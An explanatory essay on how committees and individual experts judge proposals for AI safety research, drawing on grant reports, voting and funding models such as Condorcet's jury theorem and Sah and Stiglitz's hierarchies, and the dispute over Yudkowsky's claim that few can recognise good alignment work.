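# Committees and individual experts as judges of new AI safety research

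## What has to be judged, and who does the judging

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harm that AI systems might do. A large part of it is alignment research, which is about making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Somebody has to decide which projects get money and readers. Much AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so the person deciding often has no experiment to look at and has to rely on their own judgement or someone else's.

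The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, for example, lists $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, then an independent researcher, to create a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) and its alignment. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, was more excited about it than about any other in that round, but he admitted that he did not fully understand her agenda. He knew and liked some of her other work, but he relied mainly on references from a few independent researchers and from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Almost all of them thought the direction was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising one.

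They had endorsed an agenda that Kosoy first described in 2018. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is her updated account of it. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run, and tries to repair its defects one by one. One defect concerns irreversible choices. Suppose an agent must pick one of two doors and can never come back. The left door leads somewhere good in one possible world, and the right door does in another. No learning method can guarantee good results in both worlds, because the agent finds out which world it is in only after choosing. This kind of work is called agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs and make decisions, pursued as groundwork for safe AI. No test on a current chatbot would show whether it is going well. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic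 that the agenda leads to a solution, but she wrote that most of the work still lay ahead and that she found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.

Kosoy's work is a research programme, a connected series of questions and methods pursued over years, which makes it hard to judge from a single paper. People often ask her why a particular subproblem matters for alignment, and she replies that any fundamental question about intelligent agency matters. She argues that if designers don't understand some aspect of agency, their AI will either lack it and probably be too weak to protect anyone, or have it for reasons nobody understands and probably be misaligned. If she is right, a referee who reads one of her papers sees very little of the reason for writing it. But her argument may be wrong, and it would then excuse almost any piece of mathematics about agents.

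### Why the judging is hard

Research on making AI more capable has a quick feedback loop in which researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust it and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that alignment research has no such loop for its most important question, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models and probes of a network's internals, and someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the real case. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" when experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" when they may reasonably differ. They class choosing between research directions as a fuzzy task at which human judgement is systematically flawed.

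Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physics recovered from that mistake because people kept testing. An over-optimistic verdict on an AI system might come to light only after its release, when correction could be too late. (Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents doing alignment research, but they say that human research has the same weakness.)

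Some safety research is easier to judge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI agents with 28 people with safety experience on ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or auditing tools. It includes the caveat that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science, but is much less confident about conceptual work, where the main test available is for humans to think about it. Kosoy's programme falls on both sides of this distinction, since another mathematician can check each proof but the point of the whole programme is fuzzy.

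Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Richard Ngo, who won a grant from the same fund in 2020, wrote in his application that the field's foundations were "still in flux". At the time, a significant number of researchers thought the hardest problem was inner alignment (roughly, whether a trained system really adopts the goal its training rewarded), and the field had only very recently acquired a word for it. Researchers still disagree about priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, "misguided"; the remark appears in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Even the boundary of the field is in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the obvious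 definition of AI safety research, as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations actually talk. So one judge may reject a proposal that another accepts, even if neither has made a mathematical mistake.

Few people are both expert and independent. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report announced $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do independent alignment research and noted that Evan Hubinger had recused himself from the vote and the final discussion. Another copy of the report explains that Shimi had been working with Hubinger since mid-2020. The recusal was proper, but it also excluded someone who knew Shimi's work at first hand. This must happen often in such a small field. Transformer describes funders, company researchers and nonprofit staff in the Bay Area who are one another's friends, former colleagues and partners.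 Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is also one of the field's most prominent funders.

### Four decisions that people run together

When people say that the field "accepted" or "ignored" an idea, they are summarizing at least four decisions made by different people.

Funders mostly rely on ex ante review, which means judging a proposal before the work is done. The judges are foundation staff, managers of small funds, panels convened by government agencies, or private donors. Some funders also give regrantors a budget to award at their own discretion. The number of people deciding can be tiny. One participant in a Long-Term Future Fund (2023) question-and-answer session guessed that Open Philanthropy had one or two people with direct authority over alignment grants, and called that number shockingly low, though the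 guess is now three years old and may be out of date.

Publication usually involves ex post review, in which reviewers judge results once they exist. At journals and conferences, editors and programme chairs decide what to accept with the help of unpaid reviewers. Many safety researchers skip this step and decide for themselves to post their work on preprint servers or forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Companies can also hold back their researchers' papers for reasons unrelated to quality.

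A laboratory's managers and research leads decide how to allocate its staff and compute (the processing power for training and running models). A researcher with an approved project may not get far without access to a good model, and according to Transformer, some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

Either nobody decides which research gets informal attention, or hundreds of people do. Much of this attention comes from LessWrong, a community forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where membership depends on winning the trust of existing members and a job in alignment is not enough. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that the surrounding culture rewards "lone genius" technical contributions above building organisations. The claim comes from someone who wants more organisations built, but if it is even partly true, a single author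 with a striking idea is more likely to get a hearing here than in most sciences. Attention also leads to funding. Habryka mentioned Kosoy's dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum among the points in her favour.

### One judge, many judges, one author

Committee review combines the judgements of several reviewers into one decision, by averaging, voting or discussion. An individual decision-maker is one person with authority to fund or accept work, such as a programme officer, a programme director or a regrantor. Most real decisions fall between these two extremes.

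*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's gift to a research programme, a decision close to the individual end of the range. The donor chose the recipient and the amount, and said openly that he had not examined how the programme selects its applicants. A programme officer who consults advisers and outside reviewers before deciding, as happened when Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, is somewhat closer to a committee. The Long-Term Future Fund is harder to classify. Its managers score applications and average the scores, as a committee might, but one manager writes the case for each grant, and for Kosoy's grant he relied on specialists who had no vote. On a panel with a strong chair, the chair may in effect decide alone.

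Arguments about lone researchers tend to blur the distinction between a single author and a single judge. Kosoy worked alone, but a group decided on her grant. The PIBBSS donor decided alone about an organisation with many people in it. One would have to investigate whether individual judges are kinder to individual authors.

### Three questions a judge may be answering

"Is this good research?" can mean at least three things: whether the work is correct, whether it is original, and whether it would reduce risk if it succeeded.

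Correctness is the easiest of these to judge in mathematical work, if the reader has the right training and enough time. Judging originality requires knowing the neighbouring literature. Studies of reviewing usually call this quality novelty, meaning how far a work's question, method or combination of ideas is from existing work, and each study measures that distance differently. Correct work can still be unoriginal. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complain in Transformer's article that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

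The question about risk needs a view of how advanced AI will be built, and a brilliant mathematician may not have one. Kosoy writes that a proof that some design is aligned still leaves the problem of becoming confident in the proof's assumptions, much as a provably secure protocol does nothing for a user whose password is his birthday. One can accept every theorem and still doubt that anyone will build AI to which the assumptions apply. Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment separated the two questions by putting relevance and progress under different headings. Habryka's write-up separates them less clearly. Just after saying that he does not fully understand Kosoy's agenda, he says that her research seems to strike at the heart of the core problems. That is defensible as an answer about risk, though not as a verdict on the mathematics, because a person can see that a problem matters without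 following the attempted solution.

A funder also has to estimate how likely the work is to succeed, which none of the three answers supplies.

### Two kinds of error, one of them mostly invisible

A false acceptance means backing work that proves to have little value, and a false rejection means turning down work that would have proved valuable.

False acceptances leave a public record of the grant, the amount and the recipient, and later of the results or lack of them. Rejections seldom leave any public record. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, points to a full list of the winners but names none of the more than 700 other applicants. Even a list of rejections would not show which were false, because that depends on what would have happened if the work had been funded. A researcher who gets no money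 may take a job in another field, and then nobody learns what the work was worth. The false rejections that do become known are mostly those where the researcher carried on anyway and succeeded, so they are not a representative sample.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is one of the few proposals whose refusal is visible. In it, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher in the group she now leads. The page reads "Not funded", with $0 raised and no comments. It doesn't show whether that outcome was a mistake, or even whether any donor read the proposal and decided against it. Her group had spent about $400,000 from five other sources in the preceding year, so the refusal on Manifund didn't mean that the field as a whole had rejected her work.

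In AI safety, even false acceptances are hard to see. Kosoy has kept publishing since 2020, so the money plainly produced research, but we don't yet know whether that research will reduce any risk. If it never does, the fund will have made a false acceptance that no report on its grants could have revealed at the time. A judge who fears embarrassment has some reason to prefer projects that fail unnoticed or produce papers on schedule. But false acceptances can do more harm than wasting the grant. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a developer might release a dangerous system by relying on safety research that looks convincing but is wrong.

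### How the field grew up partly outside universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference. It took its present name in 2013 and made technical research its main work. Universities always had some part in AI safety. In 2003 Nick Bostrom of Oxford published his thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips without limit, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute there from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

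Supporters of AI safety research built their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Winecoff and colleagues, describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its donors mostly came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave a great deal of money through a fund that dissolved the same year, when his exchange went bankrupt.

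Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to employ safety researchers, and at first gave them a good deal of freedom. From about 2022, as their products began to sell, the companies tightened control over what staff could publish. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research let researchers work outside both universities and companies. Krueger once asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

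The separation has weakened since then. Alignment is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and Kosoy has become a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. She describes her thesis research and her independent research as "one and the same".

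## What mathematical models say about one judge and many

A funder can send a proposal like Kosoy's to one expert or to five. With five, the funder must also decide whether approval requires all of them, most of them, or any one. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built simple models of these choices. The models leave out most of what makes reviewing hard, but they show which facts the choices depend on.

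### Five judges and a majority vote

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a yes-or-no question has a right answer, that each judge picks it with the same probability p, that judges err independently and vote honestly, and that the majority decides. If p is above one half, a panel of three or any larger odd number is right more often than any one of its members, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, the panel does worse than a single member, and adding judges makes it worse.

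For five judges, the probability that the majority is right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the three terms cover exactly three, four and five judges being right. With p = 0.6 the total is 0.683, and 25 such judges would reach about 0.85. With p = 0.4, five judges manage only 0.317. A p below one half may sound perverse, since a coin would do better. But reviewers who share a mistaken view of which approaches can work could easily be wrong more often than right about proposals that use the others.

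Real panels seldom meet the independence condition, which requires that one judge's mistake not make another's more likely. Independent judges may agree often simply because they are often right, but reviewers who learned a subject from the same teachers and papers will also tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five reviewers share training that makes each of them right with probability 0.7 on 80 proposals out of 100. The other 20 use an unfamiliar approach that their teachers distrusted, and on those each reviewer is right with probability 0.2. Each reviewer is still right 60% of the time overall, and the majority is right 68% of the time, almost exactly as before, so nobody could tell from the panel's overall record that it does worse than a lone reviewer on the unfamiliar proposals. On those, a lone reviewer is right 20% of the time and the panel about 6%. A very large panel would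 get every familiar proposal right and every unfamiliar one wrong, so its accuracy would stop at 80%.

Funders can also weaken independence by accident. The US National Science Foundation designed a pilot in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals, with bonuses for good reviewing. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that such bonuses discourage reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they expect the rest of the group to disagree.

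Condorcet's result is also an awkward guide for funders because it weighs all mistakes equally. A judge who rejects every proposal is useless, but would be right 95% of the time if only five proposals in a hundred were good.

### Requiring every approval, or only one

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) treats false rejections and false acceptances as separate errors. It compares two ways of arranging two reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz had bureaucracies and markets in mind, but a grant panel that requires consensus works like a hierarchy, and a field with several independent funders works like a polyarchy.

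If each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy funds it with probability p². The polyarchy funds it with probability p + (1 − p)p, which is larger unless p is 0 or 1. So the polyarchy makes fewer false rejections and more false acceptances, however one defines a good project.

In an illustrative example, 5 of 100 proposals are good, and two independent reviewers each approve a good proposal with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Each grant costs 1, and each good proposal funded returns v. These assumptions about the proposals and reviewers are not absurdly pessimistic.

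| Rule | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded | Share of grants that are good | Net value if v = 10 | Net value if v = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 2.45 | 3.8 | 39% | 18.25 | 116.25 |
| One reviewer alone | 3.5 | 19 | 16% | 12.5 | 152.5 |
| Either approval is enough | 4.55 | 34.2 | 12% | 6.75 | 188.75 |

The strict and permissive rules differ only over proposals on which the reviewers disagree. On average there are 32.5 of these, of which 2.1 are good. Funding them all costs 32.5 and returns 2.1v, so the permissive rule is best when v is above about 15.5. The strict rule is best when v is between about 2.6 and 15.5, and below that range the funder should keep the money. A lone reviewer funds half of the disputed proposals on average, so the result always falls midway between the other two. On this arithmetic, the only advantage of a single judge is that just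 one person has to read the proposals. That advantage can matter, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the cost of evaluation when working out the best size for a committee and how much consensus it should require.

Two funders could therefore agree about every proposal and every reviewer and still want different rules because they disagree about v. Hardly anyone can say what v is in AI safety. Someone who believes in hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for a few enormous successes, will put v far above 15 and should be content with nearly nine in ten grants failing.

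The example also shows that a split verdict may be only weak evidence that a proposal is good. About 6.5% of the disputed proposals are good, compared with 5% of all proposals. The permissive rule wins at high v only because almost any proposal is worth funding when a good one is valuable enough. If shared training made the two reviewers always agree, no proposal would be in dispute, and all three rules would fund the same 3.5 good proposals and 19 bad ones.

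The comparison so far assumes that the funder can pay for every proposal that passes. A fixed budget changes the results. If there is money for six grants and the funder draws lots among the proposals that pass, the strict rule yields about 2.4 good ones, a single reviewer 0.9 and the permissive rule 0.7. The value of v no longer matters, because every rule now spends the same amount. With money for twenty grants, the strict rule would usually leave most of it unspent, so it makes sense to fund the proposals with two approvals first and then spend the rest on disputed ones.

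But reviewers can also raise or lower their bar for approval. Sah and Stiglitz considered a hierarchy and a polyarchy that must fund the same number of projects. The polyarchy then has to set a higher bar for each approval, and the better arrangement is the one more likely to pick good projects. A grant panel would therefore choose between requiring moderate support from everybody and requiring very strong support from one person.

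Reviewers may also change how strict they are without being told to. Reviewers in a polyarchy know that, unlike in a hierarchy, no colleague will check the projects they approve, and that some of the projects they see have already been rejected by another reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, under some technical conditions, they respond by being stricter. They solved one case completely, in which a good project gains as much as a bad one loses and reviewers' errors have a maximum size. In that case the polyarchy did better whenever good projects were in the minority, because each reviewer set a standard so high that no bad project could pass, and a second chance then rescued good projects without letting in bad ones. When Sah and Stiglitz had modelled reviewers with fixed habits and two types of project, they had found that a lower share of good projects favoured the hierarchy. Which structure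 does better can therefore depend on whether reviewers adjust their standards, though no reviewer of AI safety proposals has a standard that keeps out every bad one.

After missing many companies that later succeeded, the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson tried the permissive rule and began to invest whenever a single committee member voted in favour. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) discusses this case and warns that a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect. One possible reason, based on Sah and Stiglitz's argument, is that partners may vote more carefully when they know that a single vote commits the firm.

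### When one enthusiast should be enough

Under a champion rule, or golden ticket, one reviewer's strong support is enough to fund a proposal, even if the rest of the panel is lukewarm or opposed. The usual alternative is to average the scores, which has the apparent advantage of using what every reviewer knows.

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked 55 of the largest American venture capital firms how they vote, and 35 replied. For the very earliest investments, 60% used a champion rule, which lets one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% let one partner go ahead unless somebody used a veto. At the next stage only 20% used a champion rule, and for mature companies the share was lower still. The difference came mostly from the same firms changing their rule for later-stage investments.

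Malenko and colleagues explain this with a model in which a proposal's value is the sum of several qualities and each partner can see only some of them. For example, if five partners each see one quality and vote yes when it is above 5, a proposal with a 6 on every quality totals 30 and gets five votes. A proposal with a 40 on one quality and a 1 on the other four totals 44 but gets only one vote. Averaging the partners' scores doesn't help if the scoring form stops at 10, because the second proposal then averages 2.8 and the first averages 6.

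How much this matters depends on whether a very valuable proposal gets its value from one enormous quality or from several fairly high ones. If the qualities follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are uncommon but far from negligible, an enormous total usually contains one enormous quality and several ordinary ones, which mathematicians call the catastrophe principle. If they follow something like the normal curve, an unusually high total usually comes from several fairly high qualities, and a majority vote will find it more reliably. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, Malenko and colleagues put the chance of catching at least one investment that returns ten times its cost at 55.7% under a champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% under unanimity. *Catching outliers*, the later version by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues that the *Journal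 of Finance* accepted in 2024, still finds that the champion rule is best if values are heavy-tailed enough and that more consensus is better otherwise.

The argument for the champion rule holds only under certain conditions. Value in the model is a sum, so partners who could report exactly what they saw, and trusted one another's reports, would do best by adding up their numbers. The champion rule has an advantage when partners use a ballot or a ten-point scale, because it recovers strength of opinion that those methods lose. The argument also requires the value of alignment research to be heavy-tailed in a particular way, which is plausible but which nobody has shown.

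The enthusiast may also be mistaken. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes two interpretations of a lone high score. In the first, the supporter may know something that is lost in the average, because reviewers mark down work that is intellectually distant from their own and weigh criteria unevenly. In the second, each score is the panel's shared estimate plus random error, so a rule that acts on one reviewer's score is acting on the error.

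If a proposal scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 9, and the reviewers are equally good, with independent and equally large errors, the 9 should get a fifth of the weight. The mean, 5.8, is then the best summary of what the reviewers know. Relying on the highest score is worse than relying on one chosen at random, because the highest of five is the most likely to contain a large error in the proposal's favour. With normally distributed errors, it is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. But if only the reviewer who gave the 9 has followed the relevant literature, that score may be the only one worth considering.

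A panel can't tell which is the case from the numbers alone. It could ask the enthusiast for reasons, or check whether people with more expertise are more often the enthusiasts. A choice experiment with biomedical researchers hints at such a link. *Choose Your Moments* reports that they preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, and that those with the most expertise on a proposal had the strongest preference. But this is evidence about the researchers' taste. In Wang's own test on papers that a conference had rejected, ranking by average score did better than looking for lone supporters.

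Champions can also have private motives. Malenko and colleagues found that if members gain personally from some projects, the harm from pushing pet projects can outweigh the champion rule's benefits, making ordinary voting the better choice. This is a concern for AI safety, where the best-informed champion may be a collaborator of the applicant, as Evan Hubinger was of Adam Shimi. A colleague may make favouritism harder even without adding any knowledge. Hacamo (2025), in *WashU 2025 Discussion*, summarises a study by Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray in which start-up judges working alone gave higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or old school. This bias largely disappeared when they judged in groups.

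### Judging before the work and judging after it

All these models treat the proposals as given, but researchers choose what to propose with the judges in mind. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) argue in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that review before a study is done (ex ante) and review afterwards (ex post) push researchers towards different questions.

Some models assume that reviewers value research for changing beliefs. The value of an experiment is then the sum, over its possible results, of each result's probability times the value of the change in belief it would cause. An applicant may be sure that an experiment will overturn the accepted view, but reviewers judge the proposal using their own probabilities and expect the experiment to confirm what they already think. Once the experiment is done, reviewers can see the result and whether the applicant was right.

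Gross and Bergstrom illustrate this with an imaginary experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of scientists are almost certain that there is no life and 30% are almost certain that there is. A scientist values the result at 1 if it changes her mind and at 0 if it doesn't.

A researcher who believes in Martian life expects her result to convert 70% of the field, so she values the experiment at 0.7 for publication. A researcher on the other side expects to convert 30% and values it at 0.3. If either applies for a grant, reviewers who care only about what they themselves will learn value the proposal at zero, since each is sure of learning nothing. Reviewers who consider the whole field value it at 0.3 or 0.7, depending on their camp, for an average of 0.42. A funder could therefore save some proposals from rejection by telling reviewers to consider what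 their colleagues would learn. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that reviewers rely on their own beliefs when a proposal is far from their expertise, because they don't know where the field disagrees. They see this as an argument for convening panels, where discussion reveals the disagreement.

In the same example, a representative panel that takes the wider view gives the Mars proposal 0.42 every time, while a single programme officer gives it either 0.7 or 0.3. An applicant with an unpopular belief could therefore do better with a single officer than with the panel, but could also do worse, depending on the officer.

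Their "lone wolf" case is closer still to an independent researcher with an unusual programme. One investigator disagrees with a community whose members all think alike. If she is working for publication, her best question is one where she is certain of the answer and the others are largely convinced of the opposite, but not so completely that they would dismiss her result as a fluke. If she needs a grant first, her own belief does not help her, and her best question is one where her reviewers think either answer equally likely. In this model, cautious proposals are a sensible response to ex ante review, so the funders' own procedure is partly responsible for the cautious proposals they complain about.

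The model assumes that scientists who disagree about what is true still agree about how to interpret the evidence once it arrives, which is often not the case in AI safety. The assumption is reasonable for a Mars probe but much less so for agent foundations, where critics can accept a theorem and still doubt its relevance. Judging work after it is done helps the unconventional researcher only if the finished work can persuade people. Gross and Bergstrom also say that their analysis works best for questions of roughly equal importance, and that it can't be used to determine whether either kind of review is good for science overall.

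Ex post review also discourages risk. Others can see a researcher's results but not how hard she worked or how much risk she took, so a bold project that fails looks much like idleness. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* attributes part of scientists' caution to this, together with the lack of a central authority that could allocate prestige differently. Researchers also have to support themselves until they have results to review, so those without savings or a tolerant employer need a grant first.

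### Dividing researchers among rival approaches

In most of these models, proposals are judged one at a time. The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the best choice for each scientist separately may be a poor choice for the community. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approach A has a 50% chance of solving some problem if ten researchers all work on it. If two of them moved to a less promising approach B, A's chance would fall to 48% and B would have a 15% chance. The chance that at least one approach works would then be about 56%, provided that A and B succeed or fail independently. But if each researcher chose the more promising approach, all ten would choose A, and so would a panel that ranked the ten proposals by their individual promise.

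Kitcher's remedy was ambition, because a researcher who wants credit for the discovery has about a 5% chance of getting it as one of ten on approach A and perhaps 7% as one of two on B, so some will switch to B for selfish reasons. Gross and Bergstrom borrow his phrase "epistemically sullied" for scientists with such mixed motives. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon replied in 2009 that real scientists don't know the chances of success or how many others are working on each approach. They proposed modeling research instead as exploring an unknown landscape, with hills where the important results are.

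Shahar Avin added a central funder to that landscape in *Centralized funding and epistemic exploration* (2019). In his simulations, the funding method affected how much of the landscape the community explored. Schemes that included random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, but the advantage depended on the landscape's size. The two reviewers above help show why. If they are even moderately good and their errors are independent, a lottery over all 100 proposals is a bad idea, since 5% of its grants would go to good work, against 39% under the strict rule. If they instead share training that leads them away from unexplored parts of the field, their approval may be a worse guide there than a coin toss. Wang notes that funders that use lotteries generally compromise by drawing only from applications that have passed a quality check.

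In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argued that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Researchers would post their work when they thought it ready, and others would then evaluate it in public. Heesen and Bright wrote that the effects of the change would be good or neutral, as far as present evidence allows a judgement. Prepublication review takes place after the research is done, so it is ex post review in Gross and Bergstrom's sense, and abolishing it would not help an applicant who can't get a grant. One objection is that outsiders, such as officials deciding whether an AI system is safe, would lose a mark of quality they can use without being experts. Another is that without editors to find readers for unknown authors, attention would go to people who are already famous.

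In a later paper with Marcus Arvan, *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, they used Condorcet's theorem to defend the proposal. They argued that an open system should bring more readers to each paper than the two or three a journal recruits, and that a larger group should judge more accurately. This argument depends on the theorem's conditions, including that judges decide independently. Readers of a public forum can see the author's name and others' votes before they make up their own minds, and a hundred readers who follow the first three may add very little to the accuracy of the verdict.

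## The dispute over who can recognise good alignment research

The jury theorem and related results assume that each reviewer has some fixed chance of being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that hardly anyone has a good chance of being right about alignment research. If so, it matters little whether a funder uses one judge or five, because neither option is likely to include someone who can tell good work from bad.

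### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the argument most directly in 2022, towards the end of a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In most fields, he says, bright young people start with an optimistic theory, learn from failure that it doesn't work, and later warn the next generation. But he expects methods that worked on weaker systems to break on AI more capable than people, and he expects nobody to survive the first serious failure. He concludes that a useful researcher has to foresee difficulties that nobody has yet run into.

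He then claims that very few people can do this. He argues mostly from his own history, saying that he noticed the difficulties without anyone arguing him into them, and that two decades after he began, nobody else had written the list. In his view, agreeing with the list doesn't make a reader his peer, because a peer could have written it unprompted. He doesn't know how to teach this ability, which he calls an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery".

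He also does not think that funders can find the ability by looking for distinguished people. Someone who became known in a field with quick feedback may do worse without it, and chose a field where talent is easy to see. Such a person probably lacks the ability anyway, because it is rare. "You cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses", he writes, though he allows that very talented people who are young, interested and well read have better odds than a stranger.

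Yudkowsky says that researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". He says funders can't recognise progress either unless he evaluates everything for them, which he doesn't have the stamina to do. On this view, a funder that relies on credentials or the field's opinion will mostly fund work that makes no real progress. He would have slightly more hope for a scheme that separated large rewards for existing good work from advance payments to people who might produce some later. But someone would still have to decide which finished work deserves a reward, and his argument implies that almost nobody can.

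All this would be hard to believe without an explanation of how so many clever people could miss the same thing. Yudkowsky had offered one in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks "When should I think that I may be able to do something unusually well?" His answer is to look at how the relevant institutions work. The people who decide may gain nothing from deciding well, or may have no way of learning whom to trust. They may also be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their own. A later chapter, *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, illustrates this last problem with venture capital, where what one investor will back depends on beliefs about what others will back. A grant-maker might likewise turn down a strange research programme that she privately admires, because she expects that no later funder will support it.

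The book's main example is the formula fed through a vein to babies who can't digest food. For decades, the standard version took its fat from soybean oil. In a trial that Yudkowsky cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil, yet most American hospitals could not get the fish-oil formula. The case is a good example of institutions failing to act on what somebody knows, but a weaker one of solitary insight, because a leading children's hospital had already worked out the remedy and a trial could show whether it was right.

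### The case for deferring to others

Yudkowsky's book also explains the difficulty for his own side well. To a stranger, someone who has found something important sounds much like everyone else who thinks they have. An honest seller of a sound used car has the same problem, because a dishonest seller would also say the car is sound.

In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, defends a strong form of epistemic modesty as a general policy. On this view, a person's beliefs should follow the opinions of those at least as well placed to judge, and she should give her own opinion no more weight than any one of theirs. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%, since he has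 no reason to favour either. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has better evidence than the onlooker about which of them is mistaken.

When an applicant is certain that the field has missed something, a funder who can't follow the mathematics has one opinion to set against many. Lewis thinks that people with a supposedly decisive argument are usually wrong, often because the experts already know the argument and consider it weak. He adds that most cranks have a story about why the experts won't listen. His test is to publish the argument and see whether informed people change their minds. A believer and a sceptic could even bet on an expert's reaction to the work, with the loser paying the expert's fee for reading it.

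In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust defends the milder claim that people may reasonably doubt their own standards of judgement when they cooperate in groups such as juries.

Yudkowsky replies that strong modesty makes people throw away evidence. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually believe they are awake, so someone who considered only her belief that she is awake would have to put the chance that she is dreaming at about a third. She can do far better by using everything else she can observe. This is a good defence for the person who has the insight, but it helps a funder only if the funder can examine the details too, which Habryka could only partly do with Kosoy's agenda.

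### What would count against each view

Yudkowsky's argument risks becoming impossible to refute. If other researchers disagree with him, he can say that they don't see the problem, and if they agree, he can say that they needed him to point it out. Only people who have the ability could confirm that somebody else has it. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* is circular in the same way. It faults Open Philanthropy for relying on credentials and urges it to hire some of the "very rare people" who can judge conceptual research on its merits, but it identifies good judges largely by whether they share its view of what makes alignment hard. When it criticised some of Manifund's regrantors on those grounds, a Manifund staff member replied that people should judge regrantors by the grants they make.

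Many other researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with smaller failures to learn from along the way. They therefore have less reason to write about a first attempt that must succeed, even if they understand well why Yudkowsky worries about it. This may also explain their silence, which he treats as evidence.

One can test parts of Yudkowsky's claim against his record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early or mid-2000s nobody had good grounds for great confidence in a fast take-off, a sudden leap from modest AI to overwhelmingly capable AI. The published arguments had gaps, and when other people later set out the case for slower progress, a number of readers moved towards it. But scoring his record also takes judgement. After commenters pointed out a more favourable reading of another example in the essay, its author proposed qualifying or dropping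 that example. A cleaner test would be to hide serious flaws in research proposals and check whether the few people supposedly able to judge such work find more of them than other researchers do.

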